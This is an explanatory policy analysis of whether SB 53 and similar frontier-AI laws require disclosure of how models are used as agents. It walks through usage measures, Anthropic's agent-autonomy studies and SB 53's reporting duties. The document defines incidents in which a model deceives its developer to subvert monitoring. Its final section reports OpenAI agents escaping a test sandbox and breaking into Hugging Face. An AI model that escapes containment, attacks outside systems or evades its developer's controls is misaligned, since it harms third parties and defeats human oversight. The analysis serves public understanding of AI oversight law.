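# Do frontier AI transparency laws require disclosure of how models are used as agents?

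## What usage data about AI agents is, and how to test a law for it

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools (a web browser, a program that runs code, a user's email account) that carries out a task over many steps with limited human input. A chatbot asked about a late parcel replies with text, while an agent might open the shop's website, find the order, and fill in and submit the refund form. The person may see only the confirmation. Usage data are measurements of how often people use a model after its release, for what tasks, with which tools and under how much human supervision.

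California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act require developers of the most capable AI models to publish or report information. The US laws apply this to frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The closest EU category is the general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. Whether these duties produce usage data about agents depends on their wording, so testing a law requires defining that data and deciding what to check in each duty.

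### Who makes, sells and uses an agent

The developer trains the model. EU law adds the provider, which places a model or system on the market, and the deployer, which uses a system in its own work. For example, a hospital might rent an appointment-booking agent from a software firm that built it on an AI laboratory's model. The laboratory is the developer and provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of the system, and the hospital is the deployer. The laboratory sees the requests arriving at its servers but not the bookings, while the hospital sees the bookings but not those requests.

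Developers also use their own models inside the company, including unreleased ones. This internal use is already large at some companies. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reported that by August, interactive AI agents at Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, ran for six times as many hours as employees worked. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed metrics for one part of internal use, the automation of AI research itself. A law could require figures on internal use but not on customer use, or the reverse.

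Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model. This document describes the model's abilities, the tests the developer ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. The two US state laws require a similar document, called a transparency report, at release.

### Facts about a model and facts about its use

Most of a system card describes the model, with statements such as "It solved 80% of the coding problems" or "We intend it for customer service." Both could be true even if no customer had ever used the model. "Customers started two million unattended runs last month" is a fact about use, and nobody can know it without counting the runs.

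*Defining AI Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction between capability, which is how well an agent performs on benchmarks (standard tests), and autonomy, which is how far it acts without the user's involvement. It adds that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. The two kinds of measurement can give very different figures. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median stretch of work between a human message and the agent's next stop lasts about 45 seconds, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic warns against reading the second number as a fraction of the first, since METR's figure measures a task's difficulty in human working time and its own measures elapsed time.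 The warning is fair, and it also means that the usage figure can't be calculated from the test score.

Knowing which model is running also doesn't show how autonomously it is being used. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) rated the autonomy of conversations from 1 to 5 and found Claude Code 0.37 points higher on average than chat and Cowork, a sister product. Among conversations with Sonnet models, the gap was 0.26 points. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agent products, found that autonomy also varies within a single product. Ordinary chat sits at the lowest of the index's five autonomy levels, while the same product's "deep research" function can reach the highest.

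### The six usage measures

The list below serves for every law and bill in the sections that follow. The examples are made up.

1. **Share of use that is agentic.** Of every 100 sessions last month, 40 involved tools and 60 were plain conversation.
2. **Length of unattended runs.** The longest 1% of runs went on for more than half an hour with nobody stepping in.
3. **Share of actions a person approves.** A person clicked "allow" before three of every ten commands.
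4. **Tools and permissions granted.** One agent in five could send email from the user's account, and one in 200 could make payments.
5. **Tasks and sectors.** Bookkeeping made up 8% of runs and work on patient records 2%.
6. **Human interventions or stops.** A person broke off one run in twelve.

The choice of unit can greatly change the result of each measure. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) tied 35% of conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer website, to computer and mathematical occupations. The same report notes that on the API, through which other companies' software calls the model, Claude Code splits coding work into smaller calls, each counted as a separate task. A developer required to report "the share of use" could accurately give three different figures, depending on whether it counted sessions, calls or volume of text.

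### What one developer has measured

Anthropic's February 2026 study shows that a developer can produce most of these figures. It used a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or sending a message) from the public API, along with sessions from Claude Code. The API data covers thousands of customers but shows each action in isolation. Anthropic can follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, but almost all of the work in them is software engineering. Claude did much of the classification, using the context of each call to estimate the task's complexity, the risk, and whether a person was involved.

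The median length of unattended runs stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over the period. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, and Anthropic infers that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product changes contributed, along with better models. If so, documents tied to releases would have missed part of the change even if they had all been accurate.

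Approvals and interruptions need to be read together. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%. People seem to stop checking each step and instead watch for problems. If a law required disclosure of the approval rate alone, the data would suggest that oversight had collapsed, which isn't clearly what happened.

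Of the tool calls made through the API, the study found that 73% showed some sign of a person in the loop, 80% had at least one safeguard (such as restricted permissions or required human approval), and 0.8% appeared to take an irreversible action. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls. The post does not include the share of all Claude use that is agentic or a table of permissions by type.

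The study describes several limits of its data. Anthropic has no reliable way to join separate API requests into one run, so it cannot say how long its customers' agents work unattended. Customers may also review the output later without Anthropic seeing it. Anthropic cannot tell whether a financial trade that Claude ordered took place, and it suspects that several of the riskiest-looking clusters were security tests. Its checks also showed that Claude sometimes detected a human where there was none, so the figures for human involvement are upper bounds. All of this comes from one company reporting on itself, and the data exist because it chose to build the tools to collect them.

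A follow-up, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Each human prompt led to about ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. The sample excluded non-interactive use, where no person takes part in the session, which the company calls "a substantial share of activity". This limits what the study can show about unattended agents, and the company lists measuring such use as a priority.

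Some of the February numbers are already dated, because manual approval was then the default in Claude Code. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on three subscription plans have started in "auto mode", in which an automatic classifier screens the actions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The earlier manual approvals may not have meant much anyway, since users approved 97% of permission prompts, according to the Japanese trade outlet ITmedia's *「危険コマンド停止率、AIは89％、人間だと14％」 Claude Codeが「自動モード」をデフォルトにした理由*. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that an agent whose human approvals are a formality has more autonomy than its settings suggest, and calls for evidence such as how long reviewers take and how often they reject or edit a proposal. A good statutory definition of the third measure would probably need to include similar evidence.

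### Four questions, and an invented return

Each law and bill in the later sections faces the same four questions.

1. **What does the duty cover?** The model, or its use?
2. **When does it apply?** Once, at release, or repeatedly?
3. **Who receives the information?** The public, a regulator, a customer, an outside assessor?
4. **Who is bound?** The developer, the provider of a product built on the model, or the deployer?

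To see what a full disclosure would look like, imagine a developer that files a return every quarter for a model called Model X. **The company, the model and every number in this table are invented.**

| Usage measure | The developer's own agent products | Customers' agents, through the API |
|---|---|---|
| Share of use that is agentic | 62% of sessions involved tools | 71% of requests involved tools |
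| Length of unattended runs | Median 50 seconds; 41,000 of 34 million runs lasted over an hour | Unknown: the developer cannot join requests into runs |
| Share of actions a person approves | 22% one by one; 61% under a standing permission; 17% with an automatic check only | Unknown; a person had some involvement in at most 55% |
| Tools and permissions granted | Code runner in 93% of sessions, browser in 38%, sending email in 9%, payments in 0.4% | Code runner in 58% of requests, browser in 21%; account permissions unknown |
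| Tasks and sectors | Software 54%, office documents 19%, finance 6%, health 2%, other 19% | Software 47%, customer service 9%, finance 7%, other 37% |
| Human interventions or stops | A person interrupted 8% of runs; the agent stopped to ask in 15% | Unknown |

Every entry is about use, which answers the first question. A benchmark score would be out of place here however impressive it was.

A second return would show how use has changed. Suppose the previous quarter had 20,000 runs of over an hour, out of 33 million. Long runs would then have doubled while the total hardly changed and the model stayed the same. A system card from the day of release could not contain that fact. A regulator who wanted to know why it happened could start by checking whether the standing permissions had grown too.

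The same usage report could be published on a website or filed confidentially with a ministry. Some disclosures made outside any legal requirement already fall between the two. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies, the company collected the data, and the groups analysed the aggregate results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined internal use in more depth, but the public version lacks most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative, because Anthropic used its right to redact it. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose that material had been redacted, but readers cannot fully check the reasoning.

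A law that binds only developers would leave gaps in the data. In the right-hand column, three of the six rows begin with "unknown", and a fourth is incomplete. The software firm or the hospital from the earlier example could fill some of these gaps, but each would know only about its own agents, and even that may take work. Of the 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, 12 gave users no usage monitoring, or only a notice once they hit a usage limit. Complete data would require duties on both developers and those running the agents, or a common technical method for linking an agent's requests together.

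### Five kinds of legal duty

Transparency laws usually impose specific duties rather than requiring transparency in general. Five kinds of duty are easy to confuse because each can produce a document that mentions agents.

A **description before release** covers what the model is, what it can do and what the developer intends it for. For Model X, the developer might disclose that the model can operate a browser and run code. The description can't include how many customers let the model do these things, because it is written before the model is released.

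A **risk assessment** is a reasoned judgement about what could go wrong, how likely it is and what the developer will do about it. A careful developer would want to include usage figures, but a developer can meet a duty to assess risk without disclosing such figures or even using them.

An **incident report** follows a particular event, such as an agent deleting a customer's records. It can describe that run in detail, including the tools and permissions involved, but it doesn't give the total number of runs, so readers can't calculate how often incidents occur. Twelve incidents in a quarter is a much higher rate if there were ten thousand runs than if there were thirty million.

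An **answer to a regulator's request** could contain all six measures, but only if an official thinks to ask for them, the regulator's legal powers cover the request, and the company has kept the data. The public usually doesn't see the answer.

**Recurring statistics** are figures that the company reports at fixed intervals under fixed definitions, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The invented return is an example, and only a duty to report recurring statistics would produce it without a further decision by an official or the company.

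Two voluntary steps in September 2026 show how incident reports differ from statistics. OpenAI released six reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its AI and said it would publish such reports regularly, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI*. Each report describes something that went wrong. The next day, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures on internal use. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on the company's main internal platform in August, and an automatic monitor blocked one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. That is over 21,000 blocked decisions in a month, a number that would be hard to interpret without the total number of decisions. Anthropic plans to publish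 these measures regularly, but it can redefine them or stop publishing them as long as no law requires them.

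## What California's SB 53 makes developers publish

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how the company handles catastrophic risk in general, and a transparency report for each new model. Neither document has to include any of the six usage measures, though a company could choose to put usage figures about agents in either one.

### Who must comply, and since when

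Governor Gavin Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025. Its requirements took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025).

The duties apply only to developers. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the policy archive AGORA's copy of the full text, defines a frontier developer as a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An earlier version of the bill set that threshold at $100 million, according to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee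 on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the amended bill.

Every frontier developer must publish transparency reports, but only the large ones must publish a framework and summarise their risk assessments. The state's Attorney General can sue large frontier developers for up to $1 million per violation. A smaller developer that published nothing would break the law but face no civil penalty under the act.

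In the earlier example of the hospital with a booking agent, the act would cover the laboratory if its model crossed the computing threshold, but not the hospital or the software firm. Fine-tuning the model a little probably wouldn't bring the firm under the act, because the definition depends on how much computing power the firm itself has used or intends to use.

### The framework and its ten topics

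Section 22757.12(a) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on its website. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics:

1. using national and international standards and industry best practice;
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing models against them;
3. applying safeguards based on the results;
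4. reviewing the tests and safeguards before deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. bringing in third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures;
7. protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's outputs) from theft or tampering;
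8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing all this internally;
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the controls on it.

All ten items concern the developer's procedures. Several would work better with usage data, especially the eighth, since a company that doesn't monitor how customers use its model will struggle to identify incidents. But a company can describe how it looks for incidents without disclosing how many agents it monitors. According to the committee's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

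A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The yearly requirement is only to review the policy, so a company that changed nothing in it could leave the same document online for years while its customers moved from chatbots to agents.

A developer can also bind itself to do more. If its framework promised quarterly figures on unattended runs, SB 53's requirement to "comply with" the framework would make that promise enforceable, and breaking it could cost the developer up to $1 million. The developer could later drop the promise by publishing a new version of the framework and a reason for the change. Even so, this is the most direct way under SB 53 to turn a voluntary measurement into a legal obligation.

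Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* scores the act against a separate list of ten principles. It marks real-time monitoring and monitoring for drift (gradual change in how a system behaves) as absent, and concludes that the act provides only "disclosure of intentions". That phrase fits the framework well but slightly understates what the transparency report requires, since large developers must also disclose the results of assessments they have already carried out.

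### The transparency report, item by item

A developer must publish the transparency report before or when it deploys a model. The table lists everything the report must contain. **The entries for Model X are invented**, as they were in the first section.

| Required item | Who must include it | Invented entry for Model X |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's website | All frontier developers | The company's home page |
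| A way for people to contact the developer | All | A contact form |
| Release date | All | 12 January |
| Languages supported | All | 40 languages |
| Types of output | All | Text and code |
| Intended uses | All | Software development, research and office work, including work through tools |
| General restrictions or conditions on use | All | No weapons work; no payments without a person's approval |
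| Summary of catastrophic risk assessments | Large only | Tests of the model's ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| Results of those assessments | Large only | Below the company's threshold in both areas |
| Extent of third-party involvement | Large only | One outside group tested the model for two weeks |
| Other steps taken under the framework | Large only | An internal safety committee approved the release |

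The first five items are contact details and product specifications, and the last four describe tests and decisions made before release. Only the remaining two, "intended uses" and the restrictions, concern what people do with the model.

The intended uses describe the developer's plans, so Model X's entry would be true whatever customers did with the model. The transparency report also doesn't have to show whether customers follow the restrictions it lists. A reader would learn that payments need approval, but not how many agents could make payments or how often a person had approved one.

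Timing partly explains why developers don't have to report past use, since a new model has no customers yet. But a developer must also report on a substantially modified version of an existing model, and by then it may have a year of records on how people used the previous version. The required items are the same in both cases. The legislature could have required developers to report past use without changing the deadline.

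The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the act requires less information in reports and frameworks than SB 1047, the broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. The legislature dropped requirements to disclose testing, among others.

### Whether a new agent product triggers a report

Under the act, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count, so a company can send a model to outside testers without publishing anything. Use by the company's own staff doesn't count either, so the agents running on Anthropic's internal platform would not have triggered a transparency report by themselves. For internal use, developers instead send confidential summaries to the state.

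Suppose a company starts selling Model X as a chatbot in January and publishes a report with it. In April the company launches an agent that uses the same model to operate a browser and send email. The April launch probably doesn't require a second report, even though customers can now use the model in a very different way. The duty to publish a report applies to a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Model X is no longer new, and the company has changed only the software around it.

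The act's definitions seem to exclude connected tools from a frontier model. They define a frontier model by its training, which must use broad data and exceed the computing threshold, and nobody trains a browser connection that way. The definition of "deploy" also refers to combining the model with "other software", which suggests that this software isn't part of the model. A lawyer could still argue the opposite, because the act defines an AI model as a kind of "system", and a system might include the tools connected to it.

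It is less clear whether the company must publish a new report if it retrains Model X to use a browser better, because the act doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer explains how it decides whether a model has been substantially modified under the sixth topic of its framework, so the requirement depends partly on a test that the developer writes for itself. A cautious company could count new tools or permissions as a substantial modification. A smaller frontier developer has no framework, so it doesn't have to publish any test.

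Changes to settings are even further from triggering a report. Anthropic's switch to "auto mode" as the default in Claude Code is directly relevant to the third usage measure, the share of actions a person approves. But a new default does not change the underlying model, so on the reading above it would not require a report. SB 53 also has no rule for updating a transparency report between releases, although it has one for updating the framework.

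### Where autonomy appears in the text

The act doesn't contain the word "agent", but the committee's analysis discusses agents as background and mentions tests in online shopping, software development and cyberattacks.

Autonomy appears in two of SB 53's definitions. The first describes an AI model as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy". This helps determine which systems the act covers, but the act doesn't require anyone to state how autonomous a given model is.

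The second is the definition of catastrophic risk: a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"; or evading the control of its developer or user.

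The legislature treated unsupervised action as one of the ways an AI model could cause a catastrophe. A developer assessing that risk would have good reason to look at usage data, since an attack is more likely to go unnoticed if many customers leave agents running for hours with nobody watching. The act requires a large developer to publish a summary of its assessment and the results, but lets the company choose its evidence. A developer could comply with an assessment based on a year of usage records or one based entirely on laboratory tests. An agent wiping a small firm's accounts would be serious for the firm, but far below the level of harm that SB 53 addresses.

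### Redactions, false statements and encouragement

A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The act doesn't set out a procedure for officials to request that information. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General ask for unredacted copies, according to the committee's analysis.

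The redaction rule has limited effect on usage data. If a company put a table of customers by sector in its risk summary, it could try to remove the table as a trade secret, but it would then have to acknowledge the gap. It can avoid this by never including the table, so readers can't tell whether a developer that publishes no detailed figures has them or never collected them.

The ban on false statements has a similar limit. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The ban would probably apply if a company claimed that its models posed little risk because a person approved every action, and knew that this was untrue. It probably would not cover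 an inflated count of customer sessions in an advertisement, because that isn't about catastrophic risk. The ban also doesn't require companies to disclose anything.

The act also says that a developer is "encouraged, but not required" to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice. The clause refers to the disclosures "described in this subdivision", meaning the items in the table above. It encourages fuller risk summaries or clearer statements of intended use, but it probably doesn't encourage usage statistics such as a quarterly report on agents.

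### What developers published in 2026

A developer can meet the transparency-report duty by including the required items in a larger document, and the act gives system cards as an example. Several system cards from 2026 show what companies choose to include when the law sets only a minimum.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (28 May 2026) opens by describing its contents as results from "pre-deployment evaluations". The *System Cards* for Claude Sonnet 5 (30 June 2026) and Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026) use the same term. In these summaries, Anthropic credits Sonnet 5 with gains in "agentic performance", and Opus 5 with gains in agentic coding, computer use and long office tasks. These claims about capability don't show how many customers run the models as agents or how closely customers supervise them.

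Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, covers both Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The two products share one document even though they permit different uses. This matches the structure of SB 53, which attaches the duty to publish to the model.

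SB 53 doesn't require developers to include figures in each model's card on how customers used the previous model. If they did, reports tied to releases could come often enough to serve as regular statistics, since four cards came out in just over three months. The card for Opus 5, for example, could have described two months of work by Opus 4.8. But if a company slowed its releases, the reports would also become less frequent, even if use was growing quickly.

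OpenAI's documents for GPT-6 Astra come closer to describing actual use. The *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports a simulation built on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, the company's coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags as the earlier model Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what its developer or user intended. OpenAI selected these tasks as a test sample, so their number doesn't show how many tasks the company's staff give to Codex, or how many of those run unattended.

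In the Astra system card, OpenAI also says that it has added monitoring for misalignment to "all tool-using inference" in external deployment. Inference is the running of a trained model, so a monitor covers every outside customer's request that involves tools. A company with such a system should be able to count those requests and compare them with the total, which would give the first usage measure. Counting tools by type would give part of the fourth. Run length would be harder to measure if OpenAI, like Anthropic, can't reliably join a customer's separate requests into one run. SB 53 doesn't require OpenAI to publish what it counts.

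Shorter documents follow the same pattern. A copy of Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a site that summarises its models, has a table for Claude Opus 4.7 that gives the release date, refers readers to the usage policy for acceptable uses, and lists where people can get the model. The list includes Claude Code, which is an agent product, along with the consumer website and several cloud services, but it doesn't give the share of work that goes through each one.

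### What the California Report recommended

Some of this information was under discussion before the legislature passed SB 53. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he criticized the bill for not accounting for whether an AI system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He had also asked three academics to lead a working group on frontier AI policy. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) released the group's final report on 17 June 2025, and SB 53's opening findings cite it.

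In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) identified five areas where developers disclosed too little: how they acquire data, their safety practices, their security practices, their tests before release, and the "downstream impact" of their models. Downstream impact concerns how models are used. They argue that a general-purpose model could in theory serve almost any purpose, but in practice people use it for some tasks far more than others, and policymakers need to know which. Developers did worst on downstream impact, averaging 15% on a 2024 transparency index of 14 developers, compared with 47% for information about risks.

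As a remedy, the report also suggested that companies that host models could publish periodic reports on adoption across the economy, counting downloads for models people download and queries or users for models they use online. Bommasani and colleagues chose hosts over developers because the developer of an open model, which anyone can download and run, may know little about where it is used.

Adoption reports of this kind would have provided recurring statistics, but on only a small part of the six usage measures. Adoption by industry is close to the fifth measure, tasks and sectors. Counts of downloads and queries do not show how long an agent worked alone or whether anyone approved its actions. The report, written when agents were newer, called the evidence on how well they worked in practice "uneven and immature".

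Bommasani and colleagues thought that most transparency measures posed little threat to privacy, but named "detailed usage data" as a possible exception. Totals such as those in the invented return would carry less risk than records of individual sessions. They also noted that US courts are more likely to uphold disclosure duties against free speech challenges if the duties are factual and not unduly burdensome. Requiring a count of unattended runs seems easier to defend on that ground than requiring a company's opinion about catastrophe. They added that disclosure costs less where companies already produce the information for themselves. Anthropic's published studies suggest that this is true of much usage data.

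SB 53 adopted much of the report. The framework it requires mainly covers safety practices, with security practices as the seventh topic, and the transparency report includes the results of tests before release. California already had a law on training data. For monitoring after release, the legislature adopted a narrow form of the incident reporting system that the report proposed. One of the act's findings states that such systems "enable monitoring of the post-deployment impacts" of AI, but incident reports cover serious failures and do not record ordinary use. The act has no equivalent of the adoption reports.

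The omission is probably due in large part to SB 53's focus on catastrophic risk, since figures on which industries use a model look more like economic statistics. In addition, the proposal was aimed at hosts, whereas SB 53 applies to developers. The largest developers do host their own models, though, and could have reported on those.

SB 53 could have brought in some usage data indirectly if it had used the number of users to decide which models to cover. Bommasani and colleagues listed the number of commercial users among the possible thresholds for such a law, and pointed to the EU's rules for online platforms, which impose extra duties at 45 million monthly users. Such a threshold would require someone to count users. SB 53 uses computing power and revenue, which a company can calculate without looking at what its customers do. The California Department of Technology must recommend by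 1 January 2027, and each year after, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The committee expected that the department could propose criteria beyond computing power and revenue. The legislature would have to vote on any change, and the required review does not cover the contents of the transparency report.

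## What SB 53 sends to the state in confidence

SB 53 also requires developers to send information to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. Large developers send summaries of how they have assessed catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, which the act defines. The Office writes a yearly report on those incidents.

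The summaries are the act's closest equivalent to a regular report on agent use, but a developer can write one without including any of the six usage measures. The table applies the four questions to each document.

| | Internal-use summary | Incident report | Annual report |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | One critical safety incident | Incidents that the Office has reviewed |
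| When it applies | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Within 15 days of discovery | Yearly from 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives it | The Office | The Office | The Legislature and the Governor |
| Who is bound | Large frontier developers | All frontier developers | The Office |

### What an internal-use summary must contain

In AGORA's copy of the act, section 22757.12(d) states the duty in one sentence. A large developer must summarise for the Office "any assessment of catastrophic risk" that concerns how the company uses its own frontier models internally. The rest of the sentence covers the schedule. The act doesn't list required items for the summary, as it does for the transparency report.

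A summary reports the company's own assessment of what could go wrong, so it doesn't have to say how many agents run inside the company, what they have access to or how long they work unattended. The company can repeat this assessment every quarter without collecting any statistics.

Suppose the developer of Model X files this summary (both examples are invented): "We assessed whether our staff's use of Model X could lead to a catastrophe, including by the model evading our monitoring. We judged the risk to be low." A more forthcoming company might add that 9,000 agents ran on an average day, that 4% of them could change important code without a person's approval, and that its monitor stopped 310 actions during the quarter. Both versions seem to satisfy the act, but the first gives an official almost nothing to follow up. With the second, an official could ask three months later why the 4%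 had risen to 12%.

The act requires summaries of "any" assessment a company makes, but doesn't clearly require a new assessment each quarter. A large developer can't easily avoid assessing internal use altogether, since its public framework must describe how it does so and it must comply with that framework. But it largely decides how often to assess it. It can also replace the three-month interval with "another reasonable schedule" by telling the Office in writing. The act doesn't specify who decides whether a schedule is reasonable.

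The act also does not define "internal use". An employee who asks an agent to write code is plainly using the model, but it is less clear whether a company that tests an unreleased model is using it or still developing it. The definition of catastrophic risk lists "development" and "use" separately. Tests can probably count as internal use, because the framework's section on internal use must cover the risk of a model getting round oversight, which could happen as easily in a test as in ordinary work. A company that wanted to report less could still argue that testing is development.

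Cal OES's web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, directs developers to a confidential portal for both summaries and incident reports. It quotes the sentence from the act and adds no guidance on what a summary should contain. Even if the portal's form included questions about agents, a developer could leave them blank and point out that the statute doesn't require the figures.

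Officials would also have trouble checking a summary. Section 22757.13, which sets out the Office's tasks, doesn't give it the power to demand the full assessment or the records behind it. The developer has no express right to redact a summary, because the redaction rule applies to documents the developer publishes, but it can leave things out when it writes the summary.

The ban on false statements gives officials some protection, since it isn't limited to public statements and so appears to cover these summaries. A company would risk a penalty if it told the Office that a person approved every agent's actions when it knew this was false. It would also risk one for knowingly false figures, if it chose to include any. So far the public has learned more from voluntary disclosure. The figures Anthropic published in September on its internal agents go beyond anything the act clearly requires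 it to tell the state in private.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

Incident reports have a tighter definition. The act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone accesses, alters or takes a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
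4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

The first and third kinds require physical injury. The second requires harm above the act's catastrophic threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth can apply to an event that harmed nobody.

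A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, so the deadline may never begin for a company that barely monitors its agents. If the developer finds that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That could be the police or another public safety agency rather than the Office. The developer can amend its report as it learns more. The public can also report incidents, but the Office is required to review only the developers' reports.

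The reporting form must have room for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. Only the last item is about use, and it takes a yes or no. The act doesn't require a developer describing an agent's incident to say which tools the agent had or how long it ran before anyone noticed, though the developer might well include those details.

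Some reports may never reach California. The Office can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards, and a developer can then comply with that instead, even if it doesn't require a report to the state.

### Who gets to see the reports

SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and reports that employees make under its whistleblower provisions from the California Public Records Act, under which people can normally request government documents. CalMatters (2025), a nonprofit news organisation that covers California politics, wrote that the incident reports would instead go to legislators and the Governor, possibly with trade secrets removed. SB 53 only says that the Attorney General or the Office "may" pass on incident reports, and that they must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security when they do.

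Even fewer people may see the internal-use summaries. The act leaves them out of the list of documents that the Attorney General and the Office may pass on, and it requires the Office to restrict access to staff with "a specific need to know". Some of this secrecy is justified, since a frank summary might describe weaknesses in a company's controls that an attacker could exploit. The justification is weaker for totals, because it is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing that a company ran two million unattended sessions last quarter.

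Of the three documents, only the annual report is meant for readers outside the agencies that handle the reports. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of official reports. The report must contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents the Office has reviewed since the previous report, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. From the same date, the Attorney General must produce a similar annual report on what employees have disclosed.

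Like the incident reports behind it, the annual report would lack the total number of agent runs, which legislators would need to calculate an incident rate. The act also doesn't require the report to cover the internal-use summaries. Because few companies train frontier models, the Office may have to be vague to keep the incidents anonymous. If two incidents occurred in a year and one had been in the news, a table of incidents by type could identify the company.

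### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test of its models' hacking ability, with the usual safety filters switched off. The agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its test. OpenAI said the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

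Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. It later counted about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed connected with the test.

Models of this kind very probably cross the act's computing threshold. Assuming these did, OpenAI still would not have had to report this to the Office as the first kind of incident, because nobody reported an injury and the accounts don't describe anyone taking OpenAI's weights.

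The second comes close in one respect, because two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk seem to have occurred here: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and evasion of the developer's control. The harm, however, falls short of the required scale. The act counts intangible property, so damage to data could contribute to the $1 billion, but no one has reported losses anywhere near that.

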